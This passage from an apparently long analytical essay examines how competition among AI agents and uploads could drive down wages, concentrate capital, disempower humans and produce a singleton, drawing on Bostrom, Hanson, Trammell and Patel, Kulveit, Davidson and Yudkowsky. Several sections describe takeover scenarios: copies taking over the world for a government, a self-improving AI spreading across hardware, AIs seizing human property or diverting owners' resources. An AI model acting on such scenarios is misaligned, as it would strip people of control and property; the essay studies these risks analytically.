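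Losses like these may explain why selection hasn't made human institutions more patient. Hanson observed in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that financial returns have long been well above economic growth rates. A patient organisation could have used those returns to buy a growing share of the world. He noted that people who learn to build wealth rarely pass the habit on to their grandchildren, and he suspected that organisations haven't yet found reliable ways to make humans carry out long-term plans.

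Selection would still act on designed AIs whose values never drift. Agents built to limit their copying would do so forever, but agents built to copy freely would also keep their values, which reduces m to zero and lets selection work at full strength. Restraint would last only if nobody ever gave hardware to an unrestrained type, or if someone stopped that type from spreading. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people alive today would, as uploads, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that increased their fitness.

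Bostrom suggested that an upload could guard against changes in its values by having a copy of itself review each modification and reverse it if necessary. This would protect the upload's values, but it wouldn't stop rivals with different values from outgrowing it.

### Bostrom's two dystopias

Bostrom's first dystopia is about uploads who outsource parts of their thinking. Once engineers can separate a mind into modules, an upload might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to express its thoughts. Eventually it might let an executive module read its goals and manage its life. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. For an upload, doing its own arithmetic is a hobby, like growing vegetables, and uploads who insist on it lose ground to more efficient competitors.

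These "mindless outsourcers" could run a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compared its inhabitants to corporations, which can be complex but have no experiences apart from those of the people in them. He didn't mind machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

Minds of roughly human size might still be the most efficient, because a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive. Bostrom saw no strong reason to count on this, since the human arrangement may be best only for brains made of neurons. In the discussion of Caplan's post, a reader proposed keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied that we know of no such part that could be removed while leaving the rest working. That is a good objection to trying it with present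 knowledge, but the outsourcers would appear only after neuroscience had advanced much further.

In the second dystopia, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humans enjoy friendship, music and games because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In an economy of uploads, the fittest agents might instead do repetitive work without a break, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

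Some apparently useless activities might survive as signals. A peacock's tail is such a burden that it proves its owner is healthy. People use wit or art to display abilities that are hard to observe directly. Bostrom doubted that this would save much of what we value. Many displays evolved to attract mates, which copies don't need. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly might verify its abilities more easily, just as banks today ask borrowers for financial statements rather than judging them by how rich they look. The displays that survived might also have little value in themselves, like the potlatch ceremonies in which rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed large amounts of property.

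In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued more optimistically that selection favours patience but not selfishness. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources first as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. If both plan ahead and pass on their values accurately, neither needs to outcompete the other. Christiano expected short-term desires to lose influence and the remaining long-term values to be more altruistic than those that guide the world today.

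His argument offers more hope for values than for wages. An altruist who postpones all enjoyment until the competition is over works as hard and reinvests as much as Bostrom's joyless workers, and so lowers wages just as much. The altruist's values would make a difference only once it could safely stop competing, which might never happen if the competition never ended.

### Dying out and shrinking as a share

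Bostrom distinguished two ways agents who enjoy life could lose to more efficient ones. They could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive indefinitely with an ever smaller share of the population and its wealth. The formula for odds describes only shares. If the slower type grows by 2 percent a year and the faster type by 7 percent, the slower type falls from 99 percent of the population to half in 92 years, but its own numbers grow more than sixfold.

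Bostrom doubted that the slower type could protect its property forever. Even if it could, he would regard the outcome as a disaster, because its competitors would take the unclaimed space, matter and sunlight and use them for something less worthwhile.

A group can keep its numbers stable and still see its wages collapse if its members sell the same kind of work as the faster type, because both then earn the same wage. Its members can keep their leisure only if they have another source of income. In 1994 Hanson advised people who didn't want to become highly copied uploads to diversify their assets and get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

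## What humans own when their wages fall

A person whose wage falls to almost nothing can still grow rich by owning part of what the machines produce. In Hanson's growth model, once machines take over, wages halve every two years along with computer prices, while output and capital grow by 45 percent a year. Someone who starts with $60,000 a year in wages and $10,000 from investments would, ten years later, earn about $1,900 in wages and about $900,000 from investments, provided they had reinvested enough to keep the same fraction of the world's capital.

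Hanson's model also lets people choose their hours. They work less once wages are negligible, but they don't stop, because he assumed that people get some satisfaction from work itself. Someone in the model who values work and leisure equally would still work half the time for almost no pay.

A person can survive without wages on a modest amount of capital. At a 5 percent return, about $27,000 yields an income at the extreme poverty line. At 30 percent, $4,500 is enough.

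The kind of assets people own matters as well as the amount. At the Malthusian limit, workers and machines earn only enough to cover their own costs, and the surplus goes to the owners of fixed factors such as land and energy. Growing competition among workers and machines therefore benefits landowners while ruining people who have only their labour to sell.

Bostrom was gloomier about human owners. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he suggested that most humans in a Malthusian future might be "idle rentiers" who barely live on their savings. Humans could own a great deal in total and still end up this way if their population grew until each person's share was tiny.

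### Keeping a share of the capital

A small difference in spending can erode the constant fraction that Hanson assumed. Suppose humans own 90 percent of all capital and rival owners, perhaps AI firms that own themselves, own the rest. Capital returns 30 percent a year. Humans spend 2 percent of their wealth a year and the rivals spend nothing, so human wealth grows at 28 percent and rival wealth at 30 percent. By the formula for odds, the human share of capital falls to half after about 110 years, although human wealth has grown 23 trillion-fold by then.

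The outcome depends heavily on how much humans spend:

| Humans spend each year | Time until they own half | Growth of their wealth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of their wealth | 110 years | 23 trillion-fold |
| 5 percent | 44 years | 59,000-fold |
| 10 percent | 22 years | 81-fold |
| 30 percent (the whole return) | 7 years | none |

People who live off the interest and never touch the principal would lose their majority in seven years, even though they would be just as rich as when they started.

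Growth on the scale of the first row would run into physical limits. If energy use rose in proportion to wealth, the world economy would need about twice the Sun's power output by then.

Once growth stops, a falling share means falling wealth. Suppose it stops when humans own half of everything, and they go on spending 2 percent of their wealth a year while the rivals save. Humans then own 10 percent after another 110 years and 1 percent after 230. Because they start this decline so rich, their wealth takes about 1,600 years to fall to its pre-boom level.

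Humans could prevent the decline by spending only what their property earns and refusing to sell any of it, since rivals can't build more land. But rivals with nothing else to buy would keep bidding up its price. The income from a plot would then be a shrinking percentage of its price, and an owner who spends 2 percent of that price each year would eventually have to sell some land every year. These sales would leave humans with less land for growing food. If they kept only 1 percent of today's farmland and pasture, each of 8 billion people would have about 60 square metres.

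### Which humans would be rich

The example treats humans as a single owner, but they own very unequal amounts. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality keeps growing unless something like a war, a spendthrift heir or redistribution interrupts it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concluded in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

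In the past, capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view for the United States. If robots can swing the hammers themselves, capital stays useful as it accumulates, and the share of income that goes to its owners rises toward 100 percent.

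About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no stocks. The richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the public stock that American households own, while the poorest half hold 1 percent. Much of poorer families' wealth is in their homes, which aren't used to make robots or energy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but most of its value comes from an ageing building and a location near other people.

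Trammell and Patel estimated that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich keep saving at higher rates and earning higher returns, inequality would rise even further. Small investors are also missing out on more of the growth, because privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

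Nearly everything eventually belongs to the people who started out richest, saved the most, took the right amount of risk and stopped their heirs from spending the money. A family that squanders its fortune can't earn it back, because there are no wages to save from. Young people depend on what their parents give them. Poor countries lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment for workers who lacked it.

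These claims concern shares. Trammell and Patel noted in January 2026 that wages might even be very high in such a world, because by full automation they mean only that production no longer needs human labour.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital. They would also tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. They considered requiring the rich by law to spend a minimum amount each year, so that the biggest savers' wealth can't outgrow everyone else's.

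The tax would have to be global because fast growth makes capital very mobile. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the low-tax country. At a return of 5 percent, that country takes about a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. At 100 percent, it takes less than a year.

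In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) questioned both the forecast and the remedy. He argued that labour's share of income reaches zero only in extreme cases, where machines substitute perfectly for people or capital keeps earning more than savers require no matter how much of it there is. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent on top, capital has to earn 33 percent a year forever. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with 70 or 80 percent of income going to capital.

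Workers would then still receive a fifth or more of a much larger output. However, rapid obsolescence does not guarantee this. In Hanson's model, machines lose about 35 percent of their value a year, and the human share of income still shrinks to almost nothing because machines are perfect substitutes for human labor. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fully machines can replace human workers.

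Albrecht objects that workers end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on 4 percent after tax. If the tax is 50 percent, a machine has to earn 8 percent before tax, so savers stop replacing machines until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. Owners couldn't avoid a global tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still avoid it by spending their money instead of saving it.

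This loss is serious while most people live on wages. It matters less as wages shrink, because people have less to lose and the tax revenue can make up for it. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth, but think limiting inequality is worth it.

A tax on land and other natural resources avoids Albrecht's problem, since landlords can't respond by supplying less land. Trammell and Patel thought it would raise too little to limit inequality today, because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. But they expect that share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. The tax could then raise almost any amount.

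In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, including several they didn't state. Humans must remain the main owners of capital and still be able to make sensible decisions about it when AI far outthinks them. The law must also keep protecting private property on any scale, up to whole galaxies. He found this combination very unlikely.

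Mowshowitz also doubted that inequality would be the main problem if the assumptions did hold. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Patel disagrees and considers such inequality hard to justify in itself. Mowshowitz conceded that great wealth tends to turn into political power, which is a better reason to worry about inequality. He added that an inheritance tax would raise little money if owners no longer died.

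People without capital would still need help, but Mowshowitz thought a very small tax could support everyone. Paying 8 billion people an income at the extreme poverty line would cost about $11 trillion a year, roughly a twentieth of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries. After ten years of growth at Hanson's rate, the cost would fall to about 0.06 percent of output, unless rising rents had made food much more expensive. It is harder to say whether anyone with the power to collect the tax would want to.

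### Whether AI workers could save

Humans might also lose their share to AIs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. Today's economy mostly serves people because people do the work and spend the money. In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of national income and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI does the work, businesses stop paying human workers and have less reason to make what humans want.

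Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay wealthy but control a shrinking part of the economy, as in the 110-year example. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen if AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or if firms stopped making goods for customers with so little to spend. Food could become unaffordable even while entertainment stayed cheap.

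*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption weakens them as forecasts, but the limit case includes it by definition.

The researcher Tom Davidson replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agreed that humans will stop earning wages but expected a small number of them to keep most of the wealth and economic power. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, rapid copying pushes their pay down to what it costs to run them. If they earn more than that, governments can tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

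A critic in the comments asked why it matters that AIs earn only enough to keep running. By the same reasoning, the critic argued, monkeys would have nothing to fear from the human economy, since humans would breed until they were at subsistence too. Davidson answered that AIs spending all their pay on computing power have no savings to buy up property or shift production toward what they want. Unlike monkeys, humans would be the economy's customers.

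The critic replied that, by this argument, companies would never grow either. Competition pushes a company's revenue down toward its costs, yet some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference. Large scale or a network of users can then give them a lasting advantage. Davidson granted that AI wages probably wouldn't reach the limit but expected them to come close.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different AIs. An AI with only its labour to sell can't save when wages are at the Malthusian limit, while one that already owns hardware or shares earns the same return on them as a human owner.

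Some AI firms would acquire capital by luck. Suppose a billion AI firms break even on average, but each gains or loses $1,000 a year by chance. After ten years, about a million of them will have gained every year and have $10,000 each. These small sums can eventually grow larger than human wealth if their owners save more than humans do. If AI firms began with a millionth of the world's capital and their capital grew 2 percentage points a year faster than that of human owners, they would own half of the total after about 690 years.

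This can happen only if the AI firms own themselves. Davidson saw no reason for competition to lead to that, because a human can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still own the profits. This is the strongest part of his case, but Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may come to own themselves in effect. Mowshowitz pointed out that AIs would find it hard to do business if they couldn't own anything, and he expected them to end up with all the capital if they could.

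Humans could also own the profits on paper but receive little of them. Davidson sketched a future in which people can compete only by using AIs that spend more than 99 percent of the resources on their own projects and leave the owner the rest. He thinks this requires AI that is at least somewhat misaligned, meaning it doesn't fully serve the interests of the people it works for.

Kulveit answered that AI could do what its developers want and still disempower people, because an institution's AI will serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. The British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual decline.

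Davidson's suggestion to tax AI income also met a practical objection. Companies already reduce their taxes by counting spending as a business expense, and an AI could do the same with almost anything it wanted for itself.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. Within two centuries, that class had become a minor force, even in countries where nobody violently seized its land. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by a writer who goes by Beren, uses this history to argue that humans could enter the age of AI owning everything and still lose most of their share.

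Beren gives several reasons why industrialists could overtake great landowners. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital that earned more than land and were easier to expand, so industrialists who began with one factory, bought with borrowed money, could get ahead by reinvesting. Landowners could in theory have bought a share of every new firm, but in a period of rapid change, most growth comes from new companies that outsiders can't easily find or invest in. A fund that tracks today's large companies misses them.

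Owners also can't charge each borrower exactly what their capital is worth to that borrower, because nobody knows in advance which ventures will succeed. Some of the gains therefore go to whoever runs the successful ones. If AIs run them and can keep what they earn, part of the new wealth goes to AIs, even though humans supplied all the original capital.

One reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another replied that eighteenth-century Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles and that few of their descendants live on rents today. Both can be right, since a family can fall behind others in a growing economy without becoming poor.

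Another objection to the comparison is that the industrialists worked for themselves, whereas AIs might work loyally for humans. One reader imagined an aristocracy that owned a share of the capital and had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching it. Such an aristocracy would probably have kept its position.

Davidson similarly argued that people can use AI to find promising new firms to invest in, just as they use professional investors now. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues replied that the law can keep people out however good their advice is. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But another participant noted that the same rules would shut out most AIs too, because the rules favour investors with access over everyone else, human or not.

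### Theft, captured governments and expropriation

The rivals could gain by taking what humans own, as well as by saving, investing and managing better. Bostrom made this point about agents who enjoy life and their more efficient competitors. The competitors might seize property in one large coup or a long series of small attacks, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. The victims could steal too, but Bostrom expected the more productive side to gain on balance.

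He thought, though, that efficient and inefficient agents would probably form mixed and shifting alliances in such a conflict rather than fight as two opposing camps, and that some of the less efficient might join the winning side on good terms. Humans could do the same if they have something to offer an ally.

Humans would depend on their property far more than they do today. A participant in the debate with Davidson observed that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Even a small constant risk of losing property becomes large over time. If humans had a 1 percent chance each year of losing their property for good, they would have a roughly even chance of keeping it for 69 years and less than a 1 percent chance of keeping it for 500.

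Kulveit and colleagues gave a reason to expect a growing risk that states will stop protecting human property. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even autocrats have had some reason to educate them and keep their support. A state that taxes AI companies and uses machines to fight its wars loses that reason. Its officials may still protect human property out of habit or conviction, but the state's survival would no longer depend on it.

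Trammell and Patel replied that power can also come from the ability to destroy. If AI makes it easier for ordinary people to build biological weapons, for example, they might remain too dangerous to ignore. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit answered that such weapons threaten humans more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The state would also have a motive to shrink a population that could make such threats, or to control it more tightly. His reply seems right for a state that runs entirely on machines, though humans might keep some leverage of this kind as long as states still depend on them.

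One proposal is to give AIs property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz doubted that this would protect humans for long, because AIs could respect each other's property and still agree to take ours. Majorities have often done this to wealthy minorities. These rights would also remove the legal barrier that, in Davidson's view, keeps AIs from accumulating any capital.

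### Guaranteed incomes and endowed copies

A government that wants to support people who own nothing has to decide who qualifies. Bostrom warned that a guaranteed minimum income for uploads would "very quickly go bankrupt" if they could copy themselves without limit.

Suppose a fund supports 8 billion humans and one upload, and the upload and its copies double in number every week. After 33 weeks the copies outnumber the humans, so the fund's obligations have more than doubled. A week later they have more than tripled. A fund that grows at 45 percent a year would have grown by less than a third in that time.

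A shortage of hardware would slow this down but not solve the problem. If the number of copies grew 4.6-fold a year, as fast as the capacity to run AI agents did recently, a fund growing at 45 percent a year would have to cut each payment by about two thirds every year. A guaranteed income would make the shortage worse, because each new copy would have money to rent hardware. Selection would then favour whoever makes the most copies, and the population would grow until the payment barely covered a copy's running cost, which could be far less than a human needs to live on.

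According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom's alternative is to make parents provide for their offspring out of their own wealth. If a copy costs $1,000 a year to run and capital returns 5 percent, each copy needs an endowment of $20,000. An upload with $1 million could make 49 copies and keep $20,000 for itself. None of the 50 could make another until it had saved more, so the number of copies can't outgrow the wealth that supports them.

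The endowment rule protects the copies' living standards but does little to keep wages up. An endowed copy can still compete for work, and it can accept lower pay because it has another income. To keep wages up, a government would have to set the endowment so high that few parents would be willing to pay it. Even a modest endowment requirement would outlaw the contract lawyer's copies, who borrow to buy their own hardware.

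A fund for humans alone avoids most of the trouble, since humans take decades to multiply. Davidson thought it would be cheap to support everyone now alive and allow up to eight children per person, with stricter limits later. But people might exploit the definition of a human. One commenter imagined parents registering enormous numbers of frozen embryos, each with an AI attached as its legal brain. Trammell and Patel noted that if a government permanently limits inequality, the groups with the highest birth rates will eventually own most of the wealth, which is a slower version of the same problem.

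Davidson also suggested a way for people to avoid depending on the state every year. A government could use a tax on AI to give everyone capital once, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. This would prevent people from falling into poverty through one bad decision. But people who spent all their interest would keep the same amount of capital while other owners' holdings grew, and at a 30 percent return their share of the economy would fall quickly. The law would have to make them reinvest most of their interest to maintain that share.

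## Whether competition leads to a singleton

People often confuse two claims about singletons. One is that competition produces a singleton, because the strongest competitor eventually overpowers the rest. The other is that only a singleton can stop competition, which is the fifth premise of the original argument. Either could be true without the other. If only a singleton could stop competition but none ever formed, competition would continue until resources ran out, and wages would fall as the economic models predict. If strong powers usually overran weak ones, a singleton might form even though the weak could have protected themselves in some other way.

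### Why restraint in one country fails

Bostrom defended the claim that only a singleton can stop competition. He asked how agents who spend some of their resources on enjoying life could survive among rivals who spend everything on growth. To prevent such rivals from ever appearing, a society would have to ban personal experiments and enhancements and never reorganise itself. He thought such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

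Bostrom's alternative was to change the fitness function, the rule that determines how many descendants or copies an agent with given traits will have. Laws and customs are part of that rule, so governments can alter it. A government could ban minds that outsource all their thinking, but it would lose their useful work. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise the agents worth protecting, so that people would still outsource the tasks where it helps most. He didn't want to eliminate the more efficient agents, because some of them, such as unconscious robots that own property, might add so much to total wealth that conscious agents end up with more resources, although a smaller share.

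Suppose that in one country the efficient agents' wealth grows by 10 percent a year, while the wealth of those who enjoy life grows by 7 percent. Each group owns half of everything. If the government takes 1.5 percent of the efficient agents' wealth each year and gives it to the others, both groups' wealth grows by 8.5 percent and neither displaces the other.

Bostrom argued that voluntary payments from people who value such agents could fail to sustain them, because the survival of a way of life is a public good. A million people may all want it to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else. The way of life then disappears, even though everyone would have preferred to pay into a common fund.

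A neighbouring country of the same size with no such tax would grow by 10 percent a year, because efficient agents own nearly everything there. It would outgrow the first country by 1.5 points a year and be ten times as large after about 150 years. Selection has stopped inside the first country, but it would still act between the two. Bostrom concluded that a power that protects less productive ways of life will become marginal, die out or give up the policy. This could happen quickly among fast-copying uploads. If all the growth rates in the example were ten times as high, the second country would be ten times as large as the first after about 15 years.

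If the first country's rulers foresee that their neighbour will overtake them, they may cut the subsidy at once to keep up, and the way of life would then shrink even before they were overtaken. A singleton has no neighbours to keep up with, so it can afford the subsidy for as long as it likes.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a country that falls behind will lose. The first country still grows by 8.5 percent a year, and its people get richer. They are in danger only if the neighbour uses its size to conquer them, outbids them for resources that both need, or takes resources that nobody owns yet.

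If a singleton settles space, its colonies might escape its control and start the competition again. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that their descendants must share this desire. It could also delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

### War and permanent alliances

Bostrom also described how a war could end in a singleton. When two species need the same resources, ecologists expect the less efficient one to die out. But intelligent agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to make those alliances permanent, for instance by letting their allies scan their minds and adjust their motives.

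In a general war for resources, rival coalitions would bargain for the support of agents who had not yet joined one. If no member of the winning coalition could later switch sides, any agents who enjoy life and had joined it on good terms would be safe forever. The coalition would also have to control its own members' growth, or a faction that multiplied faster than the rest could eventually overturn the agreement. A coalition that has no outside enemies and can prevent such a revolt is a singleton.

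Bostrom thought the war would waste resources and lives, and that someone might use a weapon that kills everyone. He argued that the powers could reach the same result more safely by setting up a singleton without fighting first.

His account depends on commitments that nobody can fake or undo. Past alliances have often split soon after winning, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1945. If AI agents can't prove their loyalty any better than governments can, the winning side in a war could just as well split afterward.

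### A leader that outgrows its rivals

A singleton could also form because one power grows faster than the others. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend is uneven, though. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

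Suppose a leader is twice its rival's size and grows 5 percentage points faster each year. By the formula for odds, it goes from 2 to 1 to 99 to 1 in

ln(99 / 2) / 0.05 = 78 years

This result requires the lead to last all 78 years. If the growth advantage instead halves every ten years, the leader's share levels off at about 80 percent. Some economic gaps last a long time. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But that gap widened by only about 0.7 percent a year, and Britain lost its place as the leading industrial economy during that time.

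For the leader to become a singleton, its rival must also be unable to copy whatever makes the leader grow faster. If the rival copies it after 20 years, the leader's share stops rising at 84 percent.

Finally, the leader must not provoke a coalition. If it has four rivals, each half its size, it starts with a third of the total. The four together stay larger than the leader for almost 14 years, and the leader needs 106 years to reach 99 percent. The rivals could use that time to attack the leader, share technology or refuse to trade with it. They would have less warning if the leader grew much faster.

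### When one competitor excludes another

The formula for odds also assumes that growth never slows. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, to describe two populations that run into limits:

growth rate of N1 = r1 · (1 − (N1 + a12 · N2) / K1)

growth rate of N2 = r2 · (1 − (N2 + a21 · N1) / K2)

Here N1 and N2 can stand for the numbers of AI workers that two powers run. K1 and K2 are the numbers each power could sustain alone, and r1 and r2 are the growth rates of N1 and N2 when resources are plentiful. The coefficient a12 measures how much one of the second power's workers slows the first power's growth, compared with one of the first power's own workers. It is 1 if both powers' workers use the same resources and 0 if they use entirely different ones. The coefficient a21 measures the reverse effect.

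To find out whether the second power survives, imagine that it is very small and the first has already reached its limit, K1. The second power can then grow only if

K2 > a21 · K1

Swapping the two powers' numbers in the same test shows whether the first power can recover from being very small. If both powers can recover, they coexist. If only one can, it excludes the other. If neither can, the winner depends on their starting sizes.

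For example, suppose the first power could sustain 100 million workers alone and the second 80 million, and that the two coefficients are equal:

| Value of both coefficients | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both persist, with 80 million and 40 million workers |
| 1 | The first power has 100 million workers and the second has none |
| 1.5 | Whichever gets far enough ahead eliminates the other |

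The weaker power survives if the coefficients are below 0.8. The growth rates r1 and r2 don't appear in either test, so a faster-growing power gains a larger share at first, but its speed usually doesn't decide whether its rival survives. The exception is when both powers fail the test, because an early lead can then affect which one survives.

Powers with secure borders and their own energy supply would have low coefficients, since each mostly limits its own growth. If they compete for energy in one world market, or for sunlight that nobody owns, the coefficients are closer to 1. The coefficients can exceed 1 if the powers sabotage or raid each other. Trade can make the coefficients negative, because each power's growth then helps the other. Bostrom's claim that restraint leads to extinction is therefore most convincing for powers that depend on the same resources and can't defend a separate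 supply.

The equations treat the coefficients as fixed, but people and AI agents can change them. A weaker power might raise K2 by copying its rival's technology, lower a21 by fortifying its border, or find an ally.

### Why a large share is not control

Having 99 percent of the world economy doesn't make a power a singleton, because a singleton must be able to stop any threat to its supremacy. If the economy grows a thousandfold, the remaining 1 percent will be ten times as large as today's whole economy. A rival that size could afford more nuclear weapons than all of today's states combined.

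A country that produces 99 percent of the world's output may lack a single decision-maker, because that output could come from millions of competing firms. Its government would be a singleton only if it could control those firms and overrule every foreign power.

A single copy family that fills most jobs is even further from being a singleton. The copies of Hanson's contract lawyer compete with one another for clients. To keep their wages up, they would have to act together, for instance by agreeing on a minimum fee and punishing any copy that undercut it. Their shared origin might help them trust each other, but each copy has its own debts and would gain by taking another's clients.

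A singleton doesn't need a large share of the economy. For example, a world government that controlled all heavy weapons could overrule everyone while spending a few percent of world income.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on one power or many

In 2008 Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether advanced machine intelligence would leave the world with many powers or one. Hanson expected many. *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), by Hanson, describes a race to build uploads in which some teams get ahead, but information leaks to the others and limits the leaders' advantage. He thought humans had left chimpanzees so far behind because chimpanzees could hardly learn any human inventions. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them.

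The researcher Carl Shulman objected that copying makes it possible to build a cartel (a group that acts together instead of competing) larger and more unified than any before it. A government could upload a few loyal experts, test their copies thoroughly and run millions of them, regularly restarting them from saved versions so that their values didn't drift. The copies could then improve their own technology and take over the world for that government.

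Hanson replied that companies seeking profit would choose sane, productive people, who are rarely fanatically loyal. He added that even twins fight and that groups united by an ideology split into factions. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project to a private company. Shulman's method of testing and restarting copies seems easier to apply to AI agents than to uploads, because developers can already test and restart AI agents, but it would unite only the copies that one owner controls.

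Yudkowsky had a different reason to expect one power to win. An AI that could do AI research would improve its own design, and each improvement would help it make the next. It would run on chips far faster than neurons, and it could spread to thousands of times more hardware within minutes. He thought the gains would stay with that one AI because AI systems' designs differed too much for them to easily share what they had learned.

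Hanson found the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario hardest to accept. He understood Yudkowsky to expect an AI to go from much less intelligent than humans to much more intelligent in under a week. That would be far faster than any earlier trend suggested, and too fast for other teams to respond. If the same growth took years, they could catch up.

Hanson also worried that talk of a winner-takes-all race could cause one. If each side believes that the other wants total victory, each will put everything into winning and refuse to share technology. Yudkowsky thought this could happen only with certain technologies. With some technologies, progress is so smooth that nobody can take over, even if everyone keeps secrets. With others, a secretive competitor can pull ahead but sharing keeps the others close, so expectations matter. With a third kind, one discovery can give its owner the option of taking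 over, however openly everyone has shared before. Yudkowsky believed that AI was of this third kind.

A reader suggested that the two were describing different periods. Many powers could exist after the first uploads, and only one after an AI began to improve itself rapidly. This would reconcile much of what they said, but the first period might still last long enough for competition to push wages down.

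### Whether a country could outgrow the world

Recent work returns to the question of how far a lead in AI can grow. Tom Davidson's essay, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers a leader that never attacks anyone. Countries today grow at roughly constant rates, so their relative sizes change slowly. Davidson argued that once AI can do all work, including physical work, extra output can buy extra labour and growth will keep speeding up. He noted that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. His simple version is

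Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k · Y0 · t)

Y0 is a country's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the leader starts at twice its rival's size, growing by 5 percent a year while the rival grows by 2.5 percent. The leader now reaches 99 percent in just under 20 years instead of 78. Its own output has grown 98-fold by then, and the rival's has not quite doubled. The equation can't hold forever, since it implies infinite output after 20 years. For the leader to reach 99 percent, the equation has to hold until the leader's economy doubles about every seven weeks. Davidson thought doubling times of a few weeks might be possible at the limits of technology.

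The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Because of trade, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to count as the leader. Davidson thought the country leading in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimated that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

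However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised suppliers in several countries, so a leader that suddenly stopped trading would suffer a large loss. In one of Davidson's examples, output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The leader still has more than half of what is left, and it soon recovers because its economy doubles every year or faster. The leader could also threaten to stop trading in order to get better terms, or gradually reduce its dependence on other countries.

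Davidson thought the strongest objection was that rivals can copy the leader. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training methods. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any AI they can pay to use. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's view that AI systems with different designs would struggle to share what they learn.

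Buyers abroad can also take apart exported robots and chips to learn how they work. American AI companies would also have good reason to sell their services to German factories, which already have the workers and machines. The factories would then build new kinds of robots, which could build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

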